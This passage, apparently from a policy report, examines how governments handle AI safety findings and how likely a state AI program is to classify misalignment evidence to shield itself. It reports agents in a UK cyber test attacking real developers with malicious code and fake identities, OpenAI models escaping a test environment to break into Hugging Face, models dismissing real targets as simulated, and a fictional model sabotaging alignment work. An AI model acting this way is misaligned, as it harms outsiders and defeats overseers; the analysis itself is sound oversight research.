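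Officials can also ask a company to keep quiet. VandeHei (2026) reported in the December Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause that work, and the discussions stayed secret for months. The article said it was unclear whether every company had complied.

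The encryption work involved a dangerous capability rather than misalignment, and intelligence officials had a plausible reason for discretion, since they feared China might steal it. If officials similarly asked a company to keep quiet about a failed safety test, nobody would have to mark a document or set a date for its release, and an outsider would have no classification decision to challenge. The company could still disclose the result unless a contract or statute prevented it.

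## How have governments handled AI safety findings so far?

The request for silence about encryption was informal. Since June 2026 the US government has also been building a formal system for testing AI models, and has published little about how that system works. In Britain, a government institute took one week to publish an account of an accident in its own testing. Both governments were handling findings about models built by private companies, so neither case fully shows how a state AI program would behave.

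### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

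The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a company would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not describe this framework as classified, and it says nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattack. The benchmarks measure how well a model can hack, not whether it does what its developers intend. A model could hack very well and still attack only what its operators told it to. Classifying the benchmark scores therefore wouldn't by itself hide evidence of misalignment, but a cyber test can turn up such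 evidence by accident, as British testers found in July.

### The halt at CAISI

Until June the main federal testing unit was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and later in 2026 the government renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story, the instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to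 keep testing models and working with other agencies.

Some officials also complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Agencies have long used secrecy against one another, and a testing unit that can't publish has less to show legislators when it asks for money. The halt could therefore have resulted partly from a dispute over who controls the work.

Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter on 26 June (Budd, 2026). He supported the order's security aims and the National Security Agency's role, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and testing organisations. His main examples were CAISI's reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had warned American businesses about security flaws.

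CAISI did publish again within weeks, about Chinese models. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. It found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping develop cyberattacks, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models tested for comparison. It also found that the model resisted certain attacks better than other Chinese models had.

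Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the tests. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average. The most capable American models, which the report did not name, averaged 28.5 steps with their safeguards switched off for the test.

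The list of CAISI's publications kept by its parent institute, NIST, also includes a later report on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out in August. By early December the unit had added guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, which is open for public comment until February 2027. The Associated Press therefore overstated the change when it reported in November that the unit had stopped publishing its research. But the unit has not published a report devoted to an American model.

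That gap may be older than the halt. The list, which may be incomplete, includes no such report since late 2024, when the unit's predecessor and the British institute jointly tested an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with those two companies did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The June instruction may have blocked future reports on American models rather than ended a regular series of them.

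There are ordinary reasons to treat the two countries' models differently. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so CAISI did not have to keep any company's information confidential. American developers let the government see models before release, and the new order promises them confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. Attackers could also use a detailed report on an unreleased American model to learn what it will soon be able to do. This risk is a weaker reason for secrecy when the model is already on sale, and weaker still when a finding describes misbehaviour without explaining how to cause it.

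### The framework nobody has published

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told Axios that the administration had finished the voluntary framework on time, but wouldn't disclose its contents. The official acknowledged that the contents were unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Four days later Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over what it sees as threats to American democracy, sent FOIA requests to four agencies. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies, the terms they had accepted, and the legal authority for the arrangement, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it was short of resources. The group sued on 1 September.

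Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the administration had shown the framework to selected AI companies but not to Congress or the public. It also argues that the secrecy slows safety work. In July, OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and two independent research groups published their own analysis the same day. According to the complaint, researchers trying to prevent a repeat cannot tell whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure.

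These are one side's allegations, and Protect Democracy clearly distrusts the administration. Its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), says the government has retaliated against AI companies before. But CBS News (2026) confirmed the group's central complaint about the missing text, reporting on 10 September that the White House still had not released the framework.

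The two sides reached an agreement later that month. But at the end of October, the cyber director's office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework had apparently not come out by early December.

If nobody has classified the framework since August, neither the ban on classifying information to conceal mistakes nor FOIA's exemption for classified records can apply to it. The government would need another exemption to withhold it. Evidently, an unclassified document can stay secret for months while a requester argues over which exemption applies.

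CAISI, the unit that might have published test results, was meanwhile moving closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. The commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, before Trump signed the order.

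In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the US center for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News carried the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which quotes no current staff. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April its director lost the job within days of being hired, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. A center with so little money and such unstable leadership might publish less even if nobody told it to.

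### Britain's own accident

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AI agents taking a hacking test had gone beyond it and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, although the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

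AISI published its *Incident Report* (2026) on 4 August, along with a longer technical report. Staff had run the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

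Much of the report is about the institute's own mistakes. Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and they did not reconsider that choice quickly enough as models improved. They were not using monitoring designed for the agents, and the institute's general security monitoring caught the traffic. Staff had also set up some tasks wrongly, so that agents believed they could succeed only by going beyond the intended limits. The institute added that this did not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

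The institute told GitHub, where most of this happened, before it published, and contacted other people affected. It also began searching old tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, and had searched about 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It stopped its most dangerous cyber tests for about two months. In October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) described what the institute had changed and announced that most testing could resume.

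On 23 October it published a second investigation, into the models' alignment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The investigators recommended that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model seems to think the situation is fake.

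A state AI program might be tempted to keep this kind of finding secret, because without it a manager could dismiss nearly any bad test result by arguing that the model had detected it was being tested.

Anthropic published its own study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the same day. Anthropic counted unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs involving Mythos 5. This matches the institute's total of 10, because the other run involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers could compare accounts from two organisations with different interests, which they can rarely do when a failure is classified.

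The institute had good reasons to disclose besides candour. The agents had left traces on a public website, and at least one outsider had already objected to the malicious code. Two American companies had to know about it. OpenAI had announced its own incident two weeks earlier, so a British admission would look less unusual. The institute could also present the episode as proof of its value, since it exists to discover what dangerous models do. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the recent incidents were stunts to show off the power of the developers' tools.

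Those reasons explain a brief notice better than they explain the details about misconfigured tasks and missing monitors, most of which outsiders could not have discovered. The institute also took a risk by naming its partners, Anthropic and OpenAI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it cannot legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. AISI's list of publications also includes a September finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

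The AI institute could be open about its accident because describing it wouldn't help anyone repeat it. National habits don't explain this openness, since the British defence ministry kept its leak of Afghan names secret for 683 days, fearing that publicity would get people killed. It would be harder to be as open about an agent that had found a way into a military network.

The table compares how long publication took in 2026.

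| Finding or document | Ready | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| British report on the July incident | Detected 28 July | 4 August | 7 days |
| British study of the alignment failures | Incident detected 28 July | 23 October | 87 days |
| CAISI's assessment of China's GLM-5.2 | Completed 8 July | 17 July | 9 days |
| American testing framework | Finished about 1 August | Apparently not by early December | More than 4 months |

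CAISI was able to publish in nine days when officials allowed it, which suggests that a shortage of staff and leaders doesn't fully explain its silence about American models.

### Faults that belong to someone else

Governments find it easier to publish failures they did not cause. In November 2026 the GAO, Congress's audit office, reported on failures of AI companies' safeguards, which is evidence that part of the US government is willing to discuss such failures in public. The report is weaker evidence of how an agency would handle its own failure, because the GAO does not build these models or answer to anyone who does.

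Anthropic concluded in a report on its own models that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from their misalignment was low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that conclusion in October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. But METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

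Anthropic may have had a sound reason to withhold the examples, since describing what a monitor misses can help someone evade it. The engineer's program could make the same argument for keeping the memo secret. But people who read only Anthropic's public version would have had too much confidence in a safeguard. This came to light because Anthropic let a reviewer see the missing material, and the reviewer then published an opinion. No outside reviewer is known to have seen the American government's unpublished assessments and published an opinion on them.

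### Has any government hidden misalignment to protect itself?

No public evidence shows that a government has protected itself by hiding misalignment in an AI model. The halt at CAISI is the closest case, but it falls well short of showing this.

The tests of motive described earlier give a mixed result. No published memo or email shows officials worrying about embarrassment, and the reported reason for withholding assessments, fear that people would misuse powerful models, is a real security concern. The choice of what to publish looks more suspicious, because CAISI has exposed weak safeguards in Chinese models but published nothing comparable on American ones. But nobody outside the government knows whether the withheld assessments are unfavourable. If most are favourable, officials have been withholding good news too, which would point to caution or habit.

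Even if the assessments are damning, the faults are those of private companies. The administration treats the success of American companies as a national goal, so it could have political reasons to protect them, and withholding the assessments for those reasons would be political secrecy. That would still differ from a program hiding evidence that its own model had defeated its monitor.

The framework is a more telling case because of who has not been allowed to see it. The risk of foreign spying is a poor reason to withhold an unclassified document from Congress, whose members could read it in confidence, especially if companies have already seen it. Officials might be protecting the companies' commercial terms or making it harder for developers to prepare for the tests. They might also want to avoid a challenge to the framework's legal basis, which they have not explained. These motives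 have little to do with misalignment, because a set of procedures need not contain any test results.

A Semafor columnist gave a more innocent explanation for the framework's secrecy, arguing that the government has nothing to hide yet. In the columnist's view, private companies know far more about AI safety than officials do, and the framework is mainly meant to give the government early notice of cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

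The argument is persuasive about the framework, but less so about test results. The day after the White House announced that its framework was finished, a British government body published findings of serious misbehaviour by American models. CAISI has access to similar models and has kept testing them. It may have found nothing comparable, or it may have unreleased findings. Because its budget is small, CAISI is more likely than the British institute to have found nothing.

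The lack of evidence of concealment is only slightly reassuring, because secret failures often take a long time to surface. The radiation memo and the bomber report each took more than four decades. The agents that worried testers in July had existed for only months, so a government that had hidden such a finding would probably not have been caught yet.

Governments have also had few misaligned models of their own to hide. That may change, because the June memorandum NSPM-11 directs American security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also calls for those systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". An agency that tried to meet this standard would have to test its models for misalignment and would then hold the results.

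The order's classified benchmarks could produce such results even sooner. The British agents misbehaved during a test of hacking ability, which is what those benchmarks measure. If an agent misbehaved in the same way in the American process, the first record of it would probably be held in a classified program, and the order does not require anyone to publish it.

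## How likely is a state AI program to classify such evidence to shield itself?

Suppose an American state AI program, run by a defence or intelligence agency, finds serious evidence against its own model. Evidence is serious if it shows that the model has acted against its operators in a way that could cause major harm, or that a safeguard the program relies on has failed. The engineer's memo about the disabled monitor would count.

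The program shields itself if officials classify the finding, self-protection is a material reason for the secrecy, and officials keep the finding from people who could force a correction. The percentages below are judgments based on the rules, the incentives and past cases, because nobody has the data to calculate them.

### Three estimates

Officials would very probably classify the finding. A failed safeguard fits easily into the category for vulnerabilities, an existing guide will often settle the question, and officials risk more by releasing too much than by withholding too much. They might classify the central fact, rather than only the technical details, 80 to 95 percent of the time. The exceptions would mostly be findings that a company or university could publish independently, or that officials wanted to spread as a warning. A civilian testing body might classify far less, as the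 British institute's prompt account of its July accident suggests.

How often officials classify such evidence to protect themselves is harder to estimate. Self-protection is a material reason if, without fear of blame, budget cuts or a shutdown, they would have released the finding, released it sooner or shown it to more people. A manager's relief that the memo is secret isn't enough. Officials classify so much by routine that embarrassment often makes no difference to the initial decision to classify. It matters more later, when someone must decide whether to declassify the file after staff have repaired the monitor and the security reason has faded.

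Aftergood thought very few classifiers knowingly withhold what should be open, while Senator Kerry thought the files he had reviewed were secret mostly for political reasons. A serious safety failure could end careers, so it probably resembles Kerry's files more than the average secret. But of the four historical cases compared earlier, only the radiation experiments left written proof that officials used secrecy to shield their program. A fair estimate is that officials would have this motive for 10 to 40 percent of the findings they classify.

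The people who could force a correction include the president's staff, legislators with clearances and an inspector general with direct access to the president or Congress. Keeping a finding from all of them for six months would matter, because the program might by then have built its next model with the same flaw. Officials who could have taken the SRAM-A missile off alert had the facts for years, but Britain's defence ministry kept its leak of Afghan names from a parliamentary committee that routinely handles secrets. If officials were already protecting themselves, they might keep the finding from everyone with this power 20 to 50 percent of the time.

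| Question | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Would officials classify the central fact? | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| If they did, would self-protection be a material reason? | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| If it was, would they keep the finding for six months from everyone outside the program who could force a correction? | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| All three | 2% | 5% | 19% |

On the best guesses, officials would classify about 18 percent of serious findings partly to protect themselves, and would also keep about 5 percent from everyone who could make them act. The low and high totals assume that all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. That could happen, because an agency that punishes people for bad news would probably score high on all three.

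The 5 percent is not an estimate of how often faults go uncorrected. SRAM-A stayed on alert for 16 years although the right officials knew about the fault.

### Why past cases can't supply the number

A historian can't calculate how often officials in secret programs conceal serious failures, because both the total number of failures and the number concealed are unknown. Suppose the historian has found four concealed failures. If half of all concealed failures come out, there were eight, but if only one in 20 does, there were 80. If the programs had between 100 and 10,000 serious failures in all, the share concealed could be anywhere from 0.08 percent to 80 percent.

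The gaps bias the record in opposite directions. Successful concealment leaves no case to count, which makes secret programs look more honest than they were. But the programs also look worse than they were, because faults that were reported and fixed within days are rarely written about. Famous cases are an especially poor sample, because most became famous through a death, a lawsuit or a leak.

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments came closest to counting such cases. It found three among about 4,000, but those were experiments rather than failures. The officials involved in 1947 also worked before presidents banned classifying information to hide mistakes and before Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978.

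Evidence about AI can also be harder to interpret than evidence about the older technologies. Anyone who checks can see that a heat shield is missing, but two honest researchers may disagree about whether a model that switched off its monitor was misaligned or confused. A manager may then be able to dismiss the finding as inconclusive instead of hiding it. On the other hand, an AI agent that escapes onto the internet may leave traces that outsiders can find, as the agents in the British test did.

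The past cases therefore show that each kind of concealment can happen, but the estimates of how often it happens are based mainly on officials' incentives. A reader who thinks most officials are conscientious could reasonably choose 1 percent instead of 5, and one who shares Kerry's view could choose 25.

### From one finding to ten

A program that tests a new model every few months might have ten serious findings within a few years. Call a finding shielded if officials classify it, do so partly to protect themselves, and keep it from everyone who could force a correction. If the program shields a share p of its findings, and each finding is independent of the others, it handles all n of them without shielding any with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that it shields at least one is therefore

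1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share shielded (p) | 3 findings | 10 findings | 30 findings |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.02 | 6% | 18% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 0.10 | 27% | 65% | 96% |

Even if officials shield only one finding in 20, a program with ten findings has a 40 percent chance of shielding at least one.

The findings would not be independent, because the same few officials would handle most of them. Suppose managers in one program in ten shield half of their serious findings, and managers in the other nine shield none. The average share shielded is still 5 percent. But the chance that a randomly chosen program shields at least one of ten findings is about 10 percent rather than 40, though a program that does shield findings will hide about five of its ten.

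If the average share of shielded findings stays the same, differences between managers always lower the chance of at least one case, but small differences lower it only slightly. For example, if half of the programs shield 2 percent of their findings and the other half shield 8 percent, the chance of at least one case in ten findings is about 37 percent.

One concealment can also lead to another. A manager who hid a failed test in March has more to lose if a similar failure comes out in September, because an inquiry might uncover both. This increases the number of later concealments but doesn't affect the chance of the first.

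An inspector who discovers one hidden failure should therefore look hard for more. In the example with one bad program in ten, the chance that a program shields its next finding is 5 percent before the inspector knows anything about it and 50 percent after the inspector has caught it doing so once.

### The argument over secret AI projects

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case against secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expected the leaders of any AGI project to keep it secret for as long as they could, because they would fear public backlash and faster competition, and might privately fear being shut down. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing funding.

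Kokotajlo thought secrecy would leave a few dozen people to check whether the models were aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide which warnings to take seriously. He expected the White House to hesitate to consult many outsiders because each one might leak. He concluded that the most likely outcome was a misaligned AI whose overseers believed it was aligned, partly because they wanted to believe the methods they had approved were sound.

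This is mostly a prediction of self-deception rather than concealment. Officials who sincerely dismiss a warning don't believe they have anything to hide. The 5 percent estimate would not include their mistake, which could be as dangerous as concealment.

Kokotajlo also expected project leaders to tell the president early. If they didn't, a whistleblower might persuade the White House to shut the project down, but a president who already knew might see the whistleblower as a traitor. If Kokotajlo is right, telling someone with the power to intervene may do little good when the project's leaders control what that person hears.

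*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and several colleagues, describes how this might happen. A company called OpenBrain works under a Pentagon contract and removes staff who sympathise with AI safety, fearing they will blow the whistle. Its testers then notice that a model called Agent-4 does better on some alignment research when they add random noise to it, as if it had been sabotaging the work. Other tools show it thinking about deception and takeover unusually often. The safety team wants to stop using the model, but company leaders reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

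Someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times* the following month, Congress issues subpoenas, and the government joins the company in a new oversight committee. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario was the writers' best guess, at each point, of what was most likely to happen next. As a forecast, it isn't evidence that officials would behave this way, but its account of ambiguity is plausible. Nobody at OpenBrain had to deny the results, because each had a possible innocent explanation.

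Leopold Aschenbrenner, also formerly of OpenAI, expected a government project by 2027 or 2028 and thought it the best of several bad options. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that without government control a chief executive might command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He trusted courts, laws and military norms that had lasted for centuries more than AI companies' special governance structures, which he said had collapsed at their first test. He also thought that competing companies would find it hard to slow down for safety, while a single project could give up some of its lead to do so.

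The last point is a good reason to think government control could reduce one motive for hiding failures, since a project without domestic competitors would have no market share to lose. But Aschenbrenner also expected a fierce race with China. He imagined leaders learning that China had stolen their model just as they were deciding, with ambiguous alignment results, whether to delay training for three months. Those leaders would have strong reasons to keep the results secret and continue training.

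Aschenbrenner admitted that he was not confident a government project would be competent. He also noted that Congress had not known about the Manhattan Project, wrote that "We probably shouldn't repeat that", and suggested that the Senate confirm the AI project's key officials. He and Kokotajlo agree that Congress should know, but they differ more about whether a project built around secrecy would tell it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critic's essay, objects to the national security framing itself and draws on research into why great powers have failed to deal with threats to humanity's survival.

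Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes a third position. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, she takes no view on whether centralising AI development under a government would be wise, but proposes ways to make it safer. Technical staff would have a duty to report dangerous results and a protected way to dissent, and a board would make decisions that bind the project. She also wants a specialised inspector general and a team that estimates risk but doesn't manage it. Because most of these reports would stay inside the government, her design would do little to stop officials classifying a finding, but it could make it much harder for them to keep it from everyone who could act on it.

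Secrecy can also be partial. Harris and Harris (2025) published *America's Superintelligence Project*, their study of security, AI control and the chain of command in a possible American project, with sensitive passages redacted.

### Don't leaders need the truth?

The leaders of a state AI program would suffer if it went badly wrong. A misaligned model might sabotage their weapons, leak their secrets or take power from them. They should therefore want to know about every serious failure, even if they would rather nobody else did. This is a strong objection to any high estimate of concealment. It is stronger for AI than for most older technologies, since the officials who hid the radiation experiments, for example, were in no danger from the plutonium.

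Governments can also move bad news quickly when they want to. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, an American system for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But CRITIC carries warnings about threats to the country, and officials usually gain credit for sending them, whereas a manager who reports a failed monitor may be admitting their own mistake.

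The objection is weakest for managers like this one, who are well below the top. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hiding the memo adds a 1 percent chance of a disaster that the manager rates as a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 1. Reporting it brings a 40 percent chance of losing a job that the manager rates at 5, an expected loss of 2, so the manager does better by hiding it. The president would rate the loss from the same disaster far above 100 and would barely notice the manager's dismissal, so the president would want the memo. Whether the president gets it depends on someone below having a reason to send it or a way to bypass the manager.

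Leaders may also want the truth without wanting to share it. A president could demand every test result, order a repair and still hide the failure from Congress until after an election. The objection would then be right about the repair but would give no reason to expect the president to be honest with anyone else. It also assumes that leaders can recognise the truth when they hear it. If two advisers disagree about an ambiguous result, a leader who has promised to win a race will find the reassuring adviser easier to believe.

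The objection is most convincing when a failure is dramatic and clearly endangers the leaders themselves, such as an agent copying itself out of a military data centre, and less convincing when the evidence is a string of odd results that might mean nothing. This is one reason the best guess is a 30 percent chance, rather than 50 or more, that a program would keep a finding from everyone who could act on it.

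### Races, evaluators and elections

A close race with a rival gives officials an honest reason for secrecy, because the rival might exploit a weakness. It also gives them more to lose if legislators hear about the failure and order a pause. A manager might hide the memo for the country's sake, sincerely believing that a pause would let China win. That still counts as self-protection, because the manager would be protecting the program by making a decision that belongs to legislators.

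Kokotajlo disputes the security argument. He once thought that openness would make rivals race harder, but came to believe that they would race about as hard as they could anyway. He wrote that China's government would probably find out what was happening through spies, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. The comparison is apt for a project's existence and general progress, but weaker for a particular way to disable a monitor, which a spy might miss. If a race raised the chance of self-protection to 30 percent and the chance of keeping the finding from everyone who could act to 40 percent, the combined estimate for all three would roughly double, to 11 percent.

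Who receives the test results would also matter. If the evaluators report to the head of the program, that person can receive bad news and decide who else hears it. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that, without safeguards, organisational incentives will favour people with less cautious views of the risk, and that fear of retaliation has often deterred staff from using existing dissent channels. She cites a 1983 National Research Council report, which warned that blurring the line between assessing and managing risks can distort how people see the risks. The council didn't recommend completely separate staff for the two tasks, because separation might have stopped them talking to each other.

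Suppose the evaluators sent their results to the program's head and to an outside board at the same time. Officials would then have to persuade the evaluators to stay silent or change what they wrote. If the chance of keeping a finding from everyone who could act on it fell from 30 to 10 percent as a result, the estimate for all three would fall to just under 2 percent.

Elections probably make governments more tempted to conceal failures but shorten the time they can keep them hidden. A government facing voters in two months has a strong reason to delay bad news, such as a failed safeguard that its opponents could easily attack. But opposition legislators have an equally strong reason to look for such failures, and a new government may be glad to expose its predecessor's mistakes. It may also keep quiet, as Labour ministers did for a year over the Afghan leak.

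### China's secrecy law

A one-party state has no opposition waiting to take office, and China's secrecy law gives officials more room to classify than Obama's order does. The legislature revised the law in February 2024, effective that May. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) puts the Communist Party in charge of all secrecy work. Information can be a state secret if its release might harm the country's "security and interests" in politics, the economy, defence or foreign affairs. Eligible subjects include science and technology, economic and social development, and anything else the national secrecy department adds. Party secrets that meet the same test are also state secrets.

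The law firm WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) noted that the definition of a state secret came from the original law. The word "interests" in that definition matters most for a failed AI test. To classify the result, an American official has to identify damage to national security, but a Chinese official could perhaps argue that public anger about the failure would harm the state's political interests.

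The Chinese law sets some limits on secrecy. The full text, in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), prohibits agencies from marking non-secret information as secret and requires them to review their secrets every year. Unless another rule applies, secrecy lasts at most 30, 20 or 10 years, depending on the level of classification. Officials can be disciplined for classifying something wrongly, failing to review it for release, or failing to classify a real secret, but only if the consequences are serious. Mishandling a secret can bring punishment even without serious consequences.

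Nothing in the law forbids officials to classify information to hide a mistake. The nearest equivalent is a regulation from China's cabinet, the State Council (2024), which bars agencies from classifying anything they are legally required to publish. Its advantage over the American ban is that a critic would not have to prove why an official classified the information. But it would help with a failed AI test only if some other law required the program to publish the result. The regulation took effect in September 2024 and also requires agencies with classification authority to keep lists of state secret matters, according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024). These lists sound much like American classification guides.

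The revised law also covers "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would have some adverse effect if leaked. An October 2023 draft had defined them more narrowly, as information whose release would hinder an agency's work or harm national security or the public interest. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School told NBC Chicago that departments might apply the label overzealously, limiting the public's right to know. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* expresses less concern. It notes that civil servants have had a duty to protect work secrets since a 2005 law, and interprets the new article as aimed at government bodies rather than at business or the public. Even under that interpretation, an official in a state AI program could use the label to withhold a test summary that was not a state secret.

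China's handling of soil pollution is a useful comparison because the information concerned public health. The CECC, a US government commission that monitors human rights in China, reported in *Soil Contamination Data Remains a State Secret* (2013) that the environment ministry had refused early that year to give a lawyer, Dong Zhengwei, the data from a national soil survey, calling the data a state secret. The government published results the following year, amid public alarm about rice tainted with cadmium, as ChinaFile's *Almost One-Fifth of China’s Arable Land is Polluted* reported. The results showed that about a fifth of arable land was polluted, according to Scientific American's *Soil Pollution in China Still a State Secret*.

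No known document shows why officials refused. The refusal looks like concealment, but they might have doubted the data or feared a panic over food. The later release shows that public pressure can work in China. It may have worked because people already knew about the tainted rice. They would have no such clue to a failed test inside a secret AI program. Political records seem even harder to obtain. Asia Times (2024) reported that the government had not yet declassified any political documents, and that under rules from 2020 agencies are supposed to consider social stability before releasing secrets.

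The difference in the written rules may matter less than the difference in who can force a correction, since the American ban on hiding mistakes has rarely helped anyone obtain a document. Managers of an American program have to worry about judges, an opposition party and inspectors who report to Congress. In China, the power to force a correction lies mostly with the Party's leaders. If they heard about a fault, they could order a repair faster than Congress could, but a manager who hid it from them would have fewer other people to fear.

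For a Chinese state program, reasonable best guesses might be a 95 percent chance that officials classify the finding, a 30 percent chance that self-protection is a material reason, and a 50 percent chance that they keep it from everyone who could act. Multiplying these gives about 14 percent, nearly three times the American figure. The range should also be wider, perhaps 4 to 35 percent, because China has released much less of the evidence that would test these guesses.

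## What would make such concealment harder?

Officials often have honest reasons to classify a safety finding, and no rule can remove a motive for hiding it. The most promising remedies are therefore designed to get the finding to someone outside the program, however it is classified.

### Withholding only the dangerous detail

A rule could require officials to publish that a safeguard failed, how often and how seriously, and let them classify only the details that would help someone cause harm.

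The health clause in the nuclear rules is the closest model, because a critic can use it without proving a motive. But its word "solely" would exclude almost every finding about a state AI program, since nearly all of those findings also concern security. An AI version would have to require officials to separate the security-related information from the rest.

The rule would take effect mainly through the classification guide. The engineer marked the whole memo about the disabled monitor Secret because one line in the guide covered "results". If the guide had one line for the method and another making failure rates public within 90 days, the engineer would have classified page two and left page one unclassified.

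No prominent case shows the nuclear clause forcing a release. The Drell panel's report on nuclear weapons, which had a separate secret section, is better evidence that the division can work, but the panel wanted to publish. A reluctant manager could argue that the failure rate is the dangerous detail, because an enemy could learn from it that the monitor can be beaten, or could write a public version so vague that it mentions only "areas for improvement". Someone outside the program would have to judge both the argument and the public version.

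### Reports with a deadline

Federal law already requires an inspector general who finds a particularly serious problem to report it at once to the head of the agency, who has seven days to send the report to Congress. Inspectors general have rarely made such reports, and they can do so only if they hear about the problem and decide that it is serious enough.

A state AI program could use reporting triggers that leave less to judgment. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical staff report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on a fixed list. She would set the threshold for reporting well below the threshold for a pause. Managers would then have less reason to hide a result, because reporting it wouldn't automatically stop their work.

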